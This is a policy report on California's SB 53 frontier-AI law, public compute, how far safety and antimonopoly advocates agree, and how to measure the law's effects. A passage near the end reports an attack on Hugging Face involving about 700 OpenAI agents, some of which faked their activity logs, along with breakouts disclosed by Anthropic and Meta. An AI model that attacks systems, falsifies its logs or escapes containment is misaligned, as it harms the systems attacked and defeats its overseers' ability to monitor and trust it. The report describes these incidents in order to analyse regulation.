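| EU AI factories | About €10 billion for 2021–27, including supercomputers | 19 sites by late 2025; the largest machine has about 24,000 chips | Researchers, start-ups and small firms |
| EU gigafactories | €20 billion in the original 2025 plan, for up to five | About 100,000 chips each | Companies and researchers training very large models |

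The machines differ greatly in how long they would take to train a model using 10^26 operations. Empire AI's first system would need about 80 years, and its second more than a decade. JUPITER, the largest machine in the EU's AI factories, would need about four months if one team had the whole computer. A gigafactory would need a month, or about two weeks with newer chips.

Only the gigafactories are clearly large enough for a challenger to train a frontier model while leaving room for others. Most users of public compute get far less than a whole machine. The EU's fast-track scheme for companies, for example, offers up to 50,000 chip-hours, about 0.07% of the training run calculated above. The scheme still suits a start-up that wants to improve an open model, and it is free for small firms.

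The National AI Research Resource pilot, which began in January 2024, quickly gave many researchers access to computing power because companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft donated to it. But a company can decline to renew its donation, and donated credits create the same conflict of interest as free tokens.

### Paying the same suppliers

Antimonopoly critics can fairly object that public compute programmes send money to companies that already dominate the market. Most of the programmes buy Nvidia chips. Governments that rent computing capacity instead will often rent it from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which increases those companies' sales even though the policy is meant to help their rivals.

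The government's chip purchases are too small to change Nvidia's position much, and owning the chips lets the government decide who uses them. Ownership also helps safety testing, because a cloud company can't stop researchers from investigating it by canceling their contract. SB 53's requirement that the state own the platform is sensible if the state can keep it in heavy use.

For example, a chip might cost $40,000, including its share of the building and network, plus $0.50 for each hour of use, while renting one costs $2 an hour. Buying saves $1.50 an hour, so it pays for itself after about 26,700 hours of use. That takes 3.4 years if the cluster is in use 90% of the time, but 5.1 years if it is in use 60% of the time, and by then many of its users will want newer chips. A state with uncertain demand should rent for the first year or two, preferably from a smaller cloud company.

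Whether the government buys or rents computing capacity, it should hold an open tender, publish the price, and require software that runs on more than one make of chip. The law should also require the program to name its private donors and keep them out of decisions about who gets access, since an AI developer could otherwise become a major funder of the researchers who test its models. SB 53 lets the University of California accept private donations for CalCompute but includes neither requirement.

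Public bodies may prefer discounted commercial AI to a computing cluster of their own. Governor Newsom announced in June that California's agencies could buy Anthropic's assistant at half price, and the University of California recently made another deal with OpenAI to give students ChatGPT. KQED's *Why California’s Universities Are Setting Up Their Own AI Data Centers* reports that the state's community colleges want $21 million next year for a more independent network, which they say would cost a fraction of commercial products. That claim should be checked against actual bills. If it is right, running open models for public colleges could create enough steady demand to justify buying chips for a public cluster.

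### Ageing chips and favoured universities

A cluster that is powerful when it opens may be modest by the time its users have learned to run it, because hardware improves quickly. The B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100, which came out about two years earlier.

Buying computing capacity in stages gives a state more by the end but less at first. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, a state that spends $20 million in each of four years ends with 55% more capacity than one that spends $80 million at the start. But it has a quarter as much in the first year and about 16% less over the four years. Spending everything at once is better for a single large training run. Staged buying suits a permanent service for researchers, many of whom can run small experiments on older chips.

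Established universities have an advantage in any competition for grants because they have staff who write applications and they often host the machine. Empire AI was designed around its members, and SB 53 gives preference to the University of California as the host of CalCompute. The volunteers' own work plan acknowledges that researchers outside the university's system have more difficulty getting computing power.

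The law could reserve perhaps 30% of the computing capacity for people outside the host institution and require the operator to publish every award. For small grants, the operator could check that each project is feasible and safe, then hold a lottery among those that pass. Small colleges would not have to write better proposals than Stanford to win, though some weak projects would be chosen. Large grants need expert review instead, because a poor choice could waste millions of dollars.

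Safety checks also have to continue after the award. Someone could use public chips to remove an open model's safeguards and then run the model to carry out a cyberattack. The operator should know who its users are, log large jobs, and keep research on dangerous abilities in a separate secure area.

Free public computing capacity could create a loophole in the safety law. SB 53 counts the computing power a developer has used, whoever paid for it, but the FRONTIER Act's tiers depend partly on spending. A company with a large public computing grant might therefore stay in a lower tier than a rival that bought the same capacity. Counting the grant at its market price would fix this. A publicly owned frontier model should have the same safety duties as a private one, since public ownership doesn't make it less dangerous.

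### Getting the money

CalCompute's history is critics' best evidence that a promise of public compute may require nothing of legislators and produce no compute. Defenders can reply that SB 53 at least kept the idea under consideration, gave volunteers a list of questions to answer, and perhaps encouraged the agency's November recommendation. Those are modest results for two bills, and no researcher has yet received any computing time from CalCompute.

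The agency proposes a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to independent verification organisations. According to The Next Web, California's legislature had passed SB 813, a bill to certify these organisations, by early September. If five developers each paid $10 million a year in fees, a 10% surcharge would raise $5 million. That would pay for 12 investigations like METR's, but funding a single $139 million training run would require a 278% surcharge. So the proposal suits the agency's plan for safety testing but could not fund a public frontier model.

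A surcharge on fees also makes thorough verification more expensive. A developer that chose a cheap, undemanding verifier would pay less towards CalCompute than one that paid for a careful assessment. A levy of 0.01% on yearly AI spending would avoid this. Five developers each spending $10 billion a year would together contribute the same $5 million, and a challenger spending $500 million would pay $50,000.

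Either kind of levy would be more dependable than an annual appropriation if the law reserves the proceeds for public compute and lets the operator start spending without another vote. The bill should also name the operator and set an opening date. If legislators can't agree on any funding, they could still adopt the earlier suggestion of a quota of free model use for outside researchers. The quota would help researchers test closed models, the task for which chips are least useful, but it would not help start-ups that need to train their own models.

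## Identifying what safety and antimonopoly advocates both support

California's Senator Scott Wiener proposed CalCompute in two bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. Each bill's sponsors, which in California are outside organisations that help write a bill and campaign for it, came from both the safety and antimonopoly camps. A legislator who needs votes from both camps will want to know how far they agree. Their agreement is easy to overstate, because two groups can back a bill for different reasons, or oppose one together and agree on little else.

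### A test for agreement

Support is joint when a safety group and an antimonopoly group sponsor the same bill or sign the same letter. It is separate when each group backs the same bill or provision in its own words. Positions are compatible when nothing one group has said conflicts with what the other wants, but this isn't evidence that they agree.

Sponsoring a bill doesn't prove that a group wanted every clause in it, since committees add and remove them. Joint sponsorship is strong evidence of shared support only for clauses that were in the bill from early on or that the sponsors argued for.

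Some organisations are easy to classify by their stated purposes. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Secure AI Project work to reduce the risks of advanced AI. The Open Markets Institute and the American Economic Liberties Project oppose monopoly, and the Institute for Local Self-Reliance campaigns against concentrated corporate power on behalf of local communities.

Others are harder to place. Encode, a youth-led group also known as Encode Justice and Encode AI, works on harm to children as well as catastrophic risk, but its work on frontier bills puts it with the safety groups. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes itself only as a public-interest group focused on emerging technologies, but its comments on frontier bills are mostly about safety. Economic Security California Action is the state arm of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns on household incomes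 as well as corporate power. The state group is placed with the antimonopoly groups here because its director, Teri Olle, backed SB 1047 as a way to hold large technology companies accountable for their "outsized influence and unchecked power".

The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of the largest technology firms, both fit in the safety and antimonopoly camps. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence of an alliance between the camps than agreement between, say, Encode and the American Economic Liberties Project.

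### The sponsors of SB 1047 and SB 53

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's April 2024 analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, lists the bill's sponsors as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action. Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored SB 53, with the Secure AI Project replacing the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Both bills therefore meet the test for joint support.

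The sponsors of SB 1047 gave legislators different reasons for supporting the bill. The Center for AI Safety cited the 2023 statement in which hundreds of experts and executives called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Encode listed the bill's safeguards and said they wouldn't burden smaller start-ups. Economic Security California Action wrote about market power, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to cloud computing and large models, and could offer better prices to the companies they favoured.

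SB 1047 would have required developers of the models it covered, and operators of large computing clusters, to publish uniform prices for access at a given quality and quantity. It would also have barred them from unlawful discrimination or "noncompetitive activity" when setting prices or deciding who got access. Cluster operators could still have given discounts to public bodies, academics and noncommercial researchers.

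If a cloud company charged its own AI partner $2 per chip-hour and a challenger $3 for the same quantity, the challenger could pay far more to train a model. A training run of 10^26 operations needs 69 million chip-hours, so the difference would be $69 million.

Two safety groups sponsored the text that contained this pricing clause, but in the committee's analysis only Wiener and Economic Security California Action, the antimonopoly sponsor, argued for it. SB 53 dropped the clause, which was the earlier bill's most direct limit on incumbents' market power, even though Economic Security California Action sponsored that bill too. SB 53 is therefore not evidence that safety groups want price rules for cloud companies.

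The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 53 has a long list of supporters registered by September 2025. It includes the Future of Life Institute, Redwood Research and many other safety groups, as well as the Midas Project and Tech Oversight California. It does not include the Open Markets Institute, the American Economic Liberties Project or the Institute for Local Self-Reliance. National groups often leave state bills to local allies, so their absence doesn't suggest that they opposed SB 53, but it does mean the antimonopoly support on record came mainly from one sponsor.

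### Whistleblowers, public compute and audits

Whistleblower protection is among the measures with the best evidence of support from both safety and antimonopoly advocates. SB 1047 included it by April 2024. SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute, and its official subject line still listed both in July 2025, after Wiener had added the safety duties.

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal conduct. But releasing an AI model without doing the tests the company promised may be dangerous without being illegal. SB 53 therefore also protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report this to the state Attorney General, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous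 internal channel and tell anyone who uses it each month what they are doing about the report.

The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem would have to rely on other laws. The September amendments also removed contractors, and the committee pointed out that this left outside testers and auditors unprotected.

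The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected that SB 53 rewrote whistleblower law for one industry and that people would disagree about what counts as a danger. Researchers do often disagree about risk, but the law protects the person who makes a report without treating the report as proof. Complying costs a challenger almost nothing unless it tries to silence or punish someone.

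Public compute also has joint support, because CalCompute was in both bills from the start. The Future of Life Institute, a safety group, supported SB 1047 but warned legislators that relying on private donations for CalCompute could lead to regulatory capture. It asked them to limit donors' influence and prefer public money, a request an antimonopoly group could also have made. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, praised CalCompute too, but opposed SB 1047, arguing that it would entrench the largest developers. A group's support for public compute is therefore weak evidence of whether it wants safety duties.

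The evidence that both camps support audits is weaker than the list of sponsors suggests. The April 2024 version of SB 1047 would have required developers to conduct audits "as appropriate" and set up a system for accrediting auditors. An Assembly committee then made outside audits compulsory from 2028, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The same committee added audits to SB 53 in July 2025, but legislators removed them in the 5 September amendments. The sponsors supported both bills throughout, so they were evidently willing to accept audits and, in SB 53, to go without them.

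Some safety groups have since backed audits more directly. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, defended the June 2026 federal draft's use of independent verification organisations, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer group, was more guarded, saying the rules would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce them. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, worried about trade secrets.

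### The 2025 moratorium

On 14 May 2025, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Five days later, about 140 organisations wrote to congressional leaders to oppose that provision. Their letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025, NCLC copy), is the broadest joint text from the two camps. Encode and ARI signed it, as did the American Economic Liberties Project, the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, Economic Security Project Action and the progressive group Demand Progress.

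The signatories wrote mostly about children, discrimination, health care and deepfakes. They mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons briefly and didn't discuss market power. They also told Congress that, in the rest of the budget package, "there are some provisions on which we will undoubtedly disagree with each other".

The Open Markets Institute didn't sign, but it opposed the moratorium separately. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Documents for the Record* (2025), from a hearing on 21 May, lists its statement next to a letter from Encode, Fairplay, Common Sense Media and the Young People's Alliance. The statement, *Open Markets Lambasts House Committee’s Blank Check to Silicon Valley Oligarchs*, called the plan a "democracy-free decade" for AI companies. Common Sense Media (2025) reported that Encode and its partners, writing for 77 groups, wanted to protect children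 and preserve laws on matters such as whistleblowing.

The Tech Oversight Project (2025) also condemned the moratorium on 12 May as a handout to large technology companies. On 14 May, the American Economic Liberties Project said in *House Republican Bill Would Block States from Protecting the Public Against AI* (2025) that the moratorium would shield "Big Tech monopolies" and other powerful companies from accountability. Its position is as well evidenced as this kind of support can be, because it both signed the joint letter and published its own statement.

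Many start-ups took the opposite view. More than 30 founders told the same hearing that a patchwork of state laws would "break" small companies. Engine, a group that represents start-ups, cited estimates that the EU's AI Act would cost a company over $200,000 at first and then nearly $80,000 a year. Engine estimated that a typical new start-up has resources of about $50,000 a month, so the initial cost would use up four months' worth.

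Engine's figures are a good argument against broad state rules on ordinary uses of AI, but they have little relevance to frontier laws. A company with $50,000 a month would have to save for more than 230 years to pay for a training run of 10^26 operations.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July 2025. Its supporters were trying to revive it by November, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *ALERT* (2025).

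### Scrutiny of OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. In 2024 the company planned to end that control, which worried some safety advocates and some antimonopoly advocates. The nonprofit's legal duty to its mission and the limits on investors' profits were supposed to stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. The profit limits also restricted how much wealth and power a successful AI company could pass to its investors.

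In December 2024, Encode asked a federal court for permission to file a brief supporting Elon Musk's attempt to block OpenAI's restructuring. In June 2025, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published *The OpenAI Files*, an online collection of evidence about OpenAI's governance, leadership and approach to safety. OpenAI had argued that it needed a more conventional structure to raise enough money. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it completed a revised restructuring in October 2025 that left the nonprofit formally in control.

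Two watchdogs that each already fit both the safety and antimonopoly camps jointly published *The OpenAI Files*. The document shows that watchdogs can combine the two sets of concerns, but it is only modest evidence that safety groups and antimonopoly groups worked together. It also concerned one company, so neither publisher was necessarily asking for a law on how AI developers should organise themselves.

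### Preemption in three federal texts

Preemption returned in 2026 in proposals that would also create federal safety duties, so safety groups found it harder to reject outright.

| Text | State laws it would displace | Safety groups' response | Antimonopoly response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Laws on developing AI models, for three years | ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed the preemption | The Tech Oversight Project opposed the draft |
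| FRONTIER Act, July | Rules on transparency, audits and reporting for catastrophic risk, with no end date | ARI still objected; AVERI welcomed the narrower scope | No clear position |
| Anthropic's draft, leaked in October | Some state AI laws | Strong criticism of the draft as a whole | No clear position |

The June draft would have left states free to regulate how people use AI. But a document from Representative Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and the draft didn't distinguish federalizing these laws from displacing them, as Roll Call reported. State attorneys general could have enforced the federal rules, although the federal government could have taken over their cases.

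Brad Carson, ARI's president, complained that the draft turned a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project separately told the Washington Examiner almost the same thing. But their priorities differed. Haworth objected mainly that the draft traded away laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection. Carson stressed that states had to be able to respond to new harms from AI while Congress was deadlocked.

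The legal researcher Charlie Bullock viewed the draft much more favorably. In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), he called it the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged that its preemption clause would make it do more harm than good as written. A group can likewise oppose a bill over one clause and support most of the rest.

The sponsors narrowed the preemption in the FRONTIER Act, but they also removed the three-year limit. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* praised some revisions and listed the remaining problems. State laws would lose force immediately, while the new market for verifiers would take years to develop. Unclear drafting might also displace laws that protect patients and consumers. Whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation, whereas the June draft had protected employees and contractors.

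No state yet requires assessments of whether a developer's safety practices are adequate, so the delay matters less for such assessments than ARI suggests. The permanent loss of states' power to require them is more serious. Congress could address both problems by preempting each state duty only when the matching federal duty takes effect, and by letting preemption expire after a few years unless it votes to renew it. It should also state plainly that California's whistleblower protections survive.

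In June, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. It then proposed a draft federal bill that would displace some of those laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). This fit its earlier position only if the draft was rigorous enough, and many safety advocates thought it wasn't. Hashim judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

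Supporters of preemption also argue that it helps competition. In January 2026, Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Federal AI Preemption Coalition Letter* asked for temporary preemption, arguing that large firms may be able to absorb the cost of differing state laws but new companies can't. So people who want to help challengers disagree about preemption, and a drafter can't assume that keeping state laws is the pro-competition position.

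### Where the two camps disagree

Antitrust exemptions divide the camps most clearly. Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund support the Schiff-Banks bill, while Hanley and Rao of the Open Markets Institute treat the companies' request for an exemption as a ruse. The April 2024 version of SB 1047 suggests a limited compromise. It would have had a state office organise confidential meetings where developers could share safety practices "in a manner consistent with state and federal antitrust laws". The bill had sponsors from both camps and needed no exemption because it didn't cover agreements to slow down.

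Safety advocates and antimonopoly advocates are each partly divided over whether models should need approval before release. SB 1047 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the June 2024 version would also have required a certificate from an accredited auditor starting in 2028. An antimonopoly group sponsored the bill, although incumbents would probably have found the certificate easier to obtain. ARI objects that the FRONTIER Act lets developers make the initial decision to release a risky model, but it has asked for a serious debate about this rather than for licences.

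Open model weights create a more basic conflict. They appeal to antimonopoly advocates because challengers can build on them without an incumbent's permission. Many safety advocates worry because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them. The amendments to SB 1047 eased the dispute by limiting the bill's shutdown requirement to copies that developers controlled, and by giving the open-source community a seat on the board that would oversee the law. They didn't settle whether a developer should publish a very dangerous model at all.

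Breaking up integrated firms is mainly an antimonopoly aim. Economic Security California Action complained that the largest cloud companies also owned businesses above and below them in the market, but SB 1047's remedy was fair pricing, so the safety sponsors didn't endorse a break-up by accepting it. Their members could reasonably disagree about break-ups, since an AI developer split from its parent company might face less pressure to release products quickly but have less money for testing.

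The camps also differ on whether catastrophic risk should come first. Steinhauser praised the June 2026 draft for focusing on catastrophic risk and loss of control, while Haworth objected that it traded away child safety and civil rights laws "for nothing in return". Their views partly overlap, since Steinhauser also credited the states with doing far more than the draft on child safety. Still, a bill that covers only catastrophic risk will probably attract safety groups more easily than it attracts Haworth's allies.

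### The evidence for each provision

| Provision | Safety supporters | Antimonopoly supporters | Strength of evidence | Main dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Encode, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Secure AI Project | Economic Security California Action | Strong: joint sponsors of SB 1047 (2024) and SB 53 (2025) | Business groups say existing law is enough |
| Public compute | The same three, and the Future of Life Institute | Economic Security California Action | Strong: joint sponsors of both bills | Money may go to dominant suppliers |
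| Rejecting the 2025 moratorium | Encode, ARI | American Economic Liberties Project, Institute for Local Self-Reliance; Open Markets Institute separately | Strong: joint letter of 19 May 2025 | Start-ups fear 50 sets of rules |
| Independent audits | Sponsors of both bills; Alliance for Secure AI | Economic Security California Action | Moderate: joint sponsors, but a committee made audits compulsory | Industry fears for trade secrets |
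| Fair pricing for models and cloud computing | Encode, Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Economic Security California Action | Moderate: joint sponsors of SB 1047, but absent from SB 53 | Little recorded debate |
| Scrutiny of OpenAI's restructuring | Midas Project; Encode separately | Tech Oversight Project | Moderate: joint publication of June 2025, but both publishers fit both camps | OpenAI said it needed to raise money |
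| Opposing preemption in the June 2026 draft | ARI, Alliance for Secure AI | Tech Oversight Project | Moderate: separate statements | Sponsors want one national standard |
| Antitrust exemption for safety work | Encode, Center for AI Safety Action Fund | None identified | No agreement | Hanley and Rao |

The strong ratings for whistleblower protection and public compute each depend on only one state organisation for their antimonopoly evidence. A campaigner who wants to claim the wider movement's support should ask its national groups to endorse a text.

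### Silence that looks like support

Opposition to the moratorium is probably the easiest evidence to misuse. The moratorium would have blocked state laws on everything from hiring software to chatbots for children, so a group could oppose it without wanting any law on frontier models. The American Economic Liberties Project's signature on the May 2025 letter is therefore evidence that it supports states' right to regulate AI, but not evidence of its position on SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act.

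Support can also go out of date. The Assembly committee cautioned in September 2025 that some groups might not have had time to revise their positions on SB 53 after that month's amendments. A supporter who registered in July, when the bill still included audits and covered contractors, may have been less happy with the version that passed. Similarly, the Tech Oversight Project's opposition to the June 2026 draft doesn't establish whether it opposes the FRONTIER Act or was won over by the narrower preemption.

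Legislators can avoid most of these mistakes by asking each group about specific clauses. California's committees already print lists of supporters and opponents. If they also let organisations register separate positions on audits, public compute and whistleblower protection, and asked them to confirm those positions after major amendments, a sponsor could no longer present support for one part of a bill as support for all of it.

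## Measuring whether the law protected safety and competition

Advocates and critics of frontier AI laws mostly argue from predictions, which eventually have to be checked. In a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting too early can lock in ineffective policies and acting too late leaves society vulnerable. One purpose of California's SB 53 is to help with this by producing information for later rules. But that information is almost all about risk, and the law doesn't require anyone to record what compliance costs or whether challengers are still entering the market.

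### What to record, and when

A reviewer should collect the first figures before companies start preparing for the law. Anthropic published its SB 53 compliance plan on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before the law took effect, and was the first major AI company to do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Figures from January 2026 would have missed some of the cost of compliance.

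| Measure | Before the law | Each year after |
|---|---|---|
| Covered developers | Number that would be in each tier | Number in each tier, and which ones moved |
| Compliance cost | What each company already spends on testing and reporting | The increase, by size of company |
| Incidents | Serious incidents known from any source | How many developers reported, how quickly, and what officials did |
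| Audit findings | Results of any voluntary audits | Share corrected on time, by severity |
| Entry and exit | Companies planning a training run above the threshold | Which of them went ahead, merged or gave up, and why |
| Dependence on incumbents' clouds | Share of each challenger's computing that incumbents supply | The same, with contract lengths and exclusivity terms |
| Clustering | Developers within 20% of a size limit | The same, with December and January revenue shown separately |

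Compliance cost is the easiest of these to get wrong. CSIS found that the state laws mostly copy what leading developers already do, so much of a large developer's safety spending isn't a result of the law. Suppose a law raises an incumbent's annual spending on testing and reporting from $11 million to $12 million, and a challenger's from $500,000 to $3 million. The incumbent's total is four times as large, but the law has cost it $1 million and the challenger $2.5 million.

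Reported incident counts are also ambiguous, because a rise can mean that models have become more dangerous or that developers have become more honest. The reviewer should check whether developers reported the incidents that became known through other sources, such as victims, journalists or outside researchers. If developers reported only two of ten such incidents, the reporting rule is failing, even if the total count is low.

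Audit findings need a severity rating because a developer could correct 18 of 20 findings and leave the two most serious uncorrected. The House bill's annual review of the verification market would supply some of the audit figures but no data for the other rows.

### Why market share is not enough

Suppose the three largest developers' share of AI revenue rises from 80% to 86% in the two years after a law takes effect. The law may have held back their rivals, but the three may also have built better models, obtained cheaper chips or bought a competitor, any of which would raise their share. A falling share doesn't show that the law left competition unharmed either. If challengers grew from 20% of the market to 25% but would have reached 30% without the law, the law slowed them down even though the market became less concentrated.

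To show that the law entrenched incumbents, the reviewer has to estimate what would have happened without it. Economists usually do this with a comparison group that the law doesn't affect. Frontier AI has almost no such group, because the leading developers all sell in California and most also sell in the EU. The reviewer can more realistically compare developers of different sizes, or the same developer before and after it crosses one of the law's thresholds.

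Companies' own records can help explain their decisions. If a challenger cancelled a large training run, its board papers might show whether it did so mainly because of chip prices or compliance costs. Records from the time are better evidence than later interviews, when the company may have an interest in blaming the law.

### French firms at the 50-employee limit

France provides unusually good data on how firms respond to a size threshold. A French firm with 50 or more employees must, among other duties, set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee, and report its labour contracts in detail every month. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses tax records from 1995 to 2007 that cover about 2.2 million firms a year, and bases its main estimates on manufacturers in 2000.

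The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but France had more firms just below 50 employees, and fewer just above, than that pattern would produce. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4% of firms with 47 and 2% of firms with 52. Firms just below 50 were also more productive than the general trend, which suggests that some of the most productive small firms chose not to grow.

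Garicano and colleagues used the shape of this bulge and the gap after it to calculate that the duties cost firms as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Their estimate ranged from 0.7% to 5.9%, depending on how quickly they assumed a firm's returns diminish as it grows. They put the loss to the economy at about 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most and large firms lost somewhat less. Small firms gained because lower demand for labour elsewhere reduced the wages they paid.

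An exemption can help small firms as a group while holding back the ones most likely to challenge large firms. This is the most important finding for frontier AI, and a good reason to track individual developers near the exemption limit as well as the average exempt firm.

The statistical method won't work for frontier AI developers, because it needs thousands of firms. If four developers had revenue near $500 million, and each was equally likely to be above or below that limit, all four would be below it by chance one time in 16. A manufacturer can also avoid hiring a fiftieth employee much more easily than a fast-growing AI company can turn away customers.

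The French duties cost more with each extra worker, so they also made firms well above the limit smaller. A safety framework is closer to a fixed cost, so it should affect growth most near the limit.

The break at 50 employees in the French data was less clear in a second dataset that counted workers differently. For an AI law, the reviewer should therefore use the revenue figure that the statute uses, including affiliates' revenue, because a press estimate could easily put a developer on the wrong side of the threshold.

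### Web vendors after the EU's privacy law

Concentration can also rise because customers react to a law. The EU began enforcing its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on 25 May 2018. For *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg scanned 27,303 popular websites 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018 and recorded the outside vendors each site used for advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and similar services. One week after enforcement began, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down about 15% from 14.5.

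Sites tended to keep the largest vendors. Johnson and colleagues measured the resulting concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of vendors' percentage shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. The index rose 17% in that first week, from 146 to 171, and 25% among advertising vendors. When a site that used both Google's advertising platform and a rival dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. When calculated without Google's and Facebook's vendors, the index instead fell 6%.

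By December, the overall index was within 1% of its starting level, although advertising remained 6% more concentrated than before. A reviewer would have found a clear increase in concentration after the first week but might have found almost none by looking only in December.

Johnson and colleagues trust their early figures more than their later ones. Websites had been adding vendors for years, so the later recovery may be partly a return to that trend. They had no unaffected websites for comparison and only one scan from before the deadline. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so some sites may have learned that they could ignore the rules. A weakly enforced AI law could likewise appear harmless to competition because companies were ignoring it.

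A similar preference for large suppliers could arise in AI. A bank that is nervous about regulation may choose a model from a well-known developer with a long safety framework over an equally safe one from a smaller competitor. But I expect the effect to be weaker than under the GDPR, which made websites responsible for their use of personal data, because SB 53 places no duties on a developer's customers.

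 reviewer could test for it by asking business customers why they rejected smaller developers.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index works poorly in a market with so few developers. Five developers with equal shares give a score of 2,000. If one closes and the other four have equal shares, the score rises to 2,500. That 25% rise is larger than the GDPR's overall effect, and it would occur even if the company closed because it couldn't afford chips, not because of the law. A list of who entered, who left and why is more informative here than any index.

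### What the first year shows

SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but a reviewer could still fill in very little of the table of measures. There is no official count of the developers the law covers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* put the number at about five to eight, but it also said that no existing model had passed 10^26 operations, which is hard to reconcile with that estimate.

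There is no official count of published frameworks or model reports. Anthropic's framework is public, but Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the media, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. In August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

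Developers can also change a framework after publishing it. Large developers must update theirs within 30 days of a material change, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). *Silent Revision*, a September 2026 study, set out to measure changes that developers had not disclosed. California could make such changes easy to detect by keeping a dated copy of every version.

**Incident reports.** California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a portal for incident reports and for developers' summaries of internal risks. Its page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no totals. The office must start publishing anonymised annual summaries of incidents by 1 January 2027. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, bars it from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The office could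 still publish the number of reports from each tier, the average delay and the number of reports that led to official action.

The best-known incidents of 2026 suggest the totals will be incomplete. About 700 OpenAI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and some faked parts of their activity logs. State officials said SB 53 did not require a report. One possible reason is that the law covers a model's deceptive behaviour only outside an evaluation, and these agents were taking a cybersecurity test. The breakouts that Anthropic and Meta disclosed days later did not trigger the law either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

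Lawyers may still disagree with the state's reading. LawAI, a legal research institute, considers it "far from clear" whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable under the California, New York or Illinois law. A reporting rule is not yet a reliable measure of safety if experts are unsure whether it covers the year's most prominent incident.

It is also hard to tell whether OpenAI fixed the underlying problems, which is what a reviewer most needs to know. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack, but they agreed at OpenAI's request not to examine how well the company had responded.

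**Enforcement.** Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the attack, but there is no public record of a penalty under SB 53. The number of penalties would be a poor measure of compliance anyway, since *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a developer's own framework. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop new AI safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

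New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's law are not yet in force, so there is not yet a year of RAISE Act registrations or any Illinois audit to provide the missing evidence.

**Compliance costs.** No official or scholarly study has measured what SB 53 costs developers, either in total or by company size. The closest public evidence comes from OpenAI, which said that tighter security for training and testing had required "substantial engineering work" and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI gave no figures, and it was describing its response to the attack rather than the cost of SB 53.

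In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring during development, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thinks such rules could create a "moat" around established developers but may also be necessary. Without cost figures from smaller developers, nobody can say how much the rules would shield established developers from competition.

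### From $480 million to $520 million

If a frontier developer's annual revenue grows from $480 million to $520 million, California treats it as a large frontier developer from the following January.

| Duty under SB 53 | At $480 million | At $520 million |
|---|---|---|
| Model report | Basic details | Also summarises risk assessments |
| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it yearly |
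| Risks from internal use | No report | Summary to the state every three months |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against safety staff | Also an anonymous reporting channel |
| Maximum civil penalty | None | $1 million per violation |

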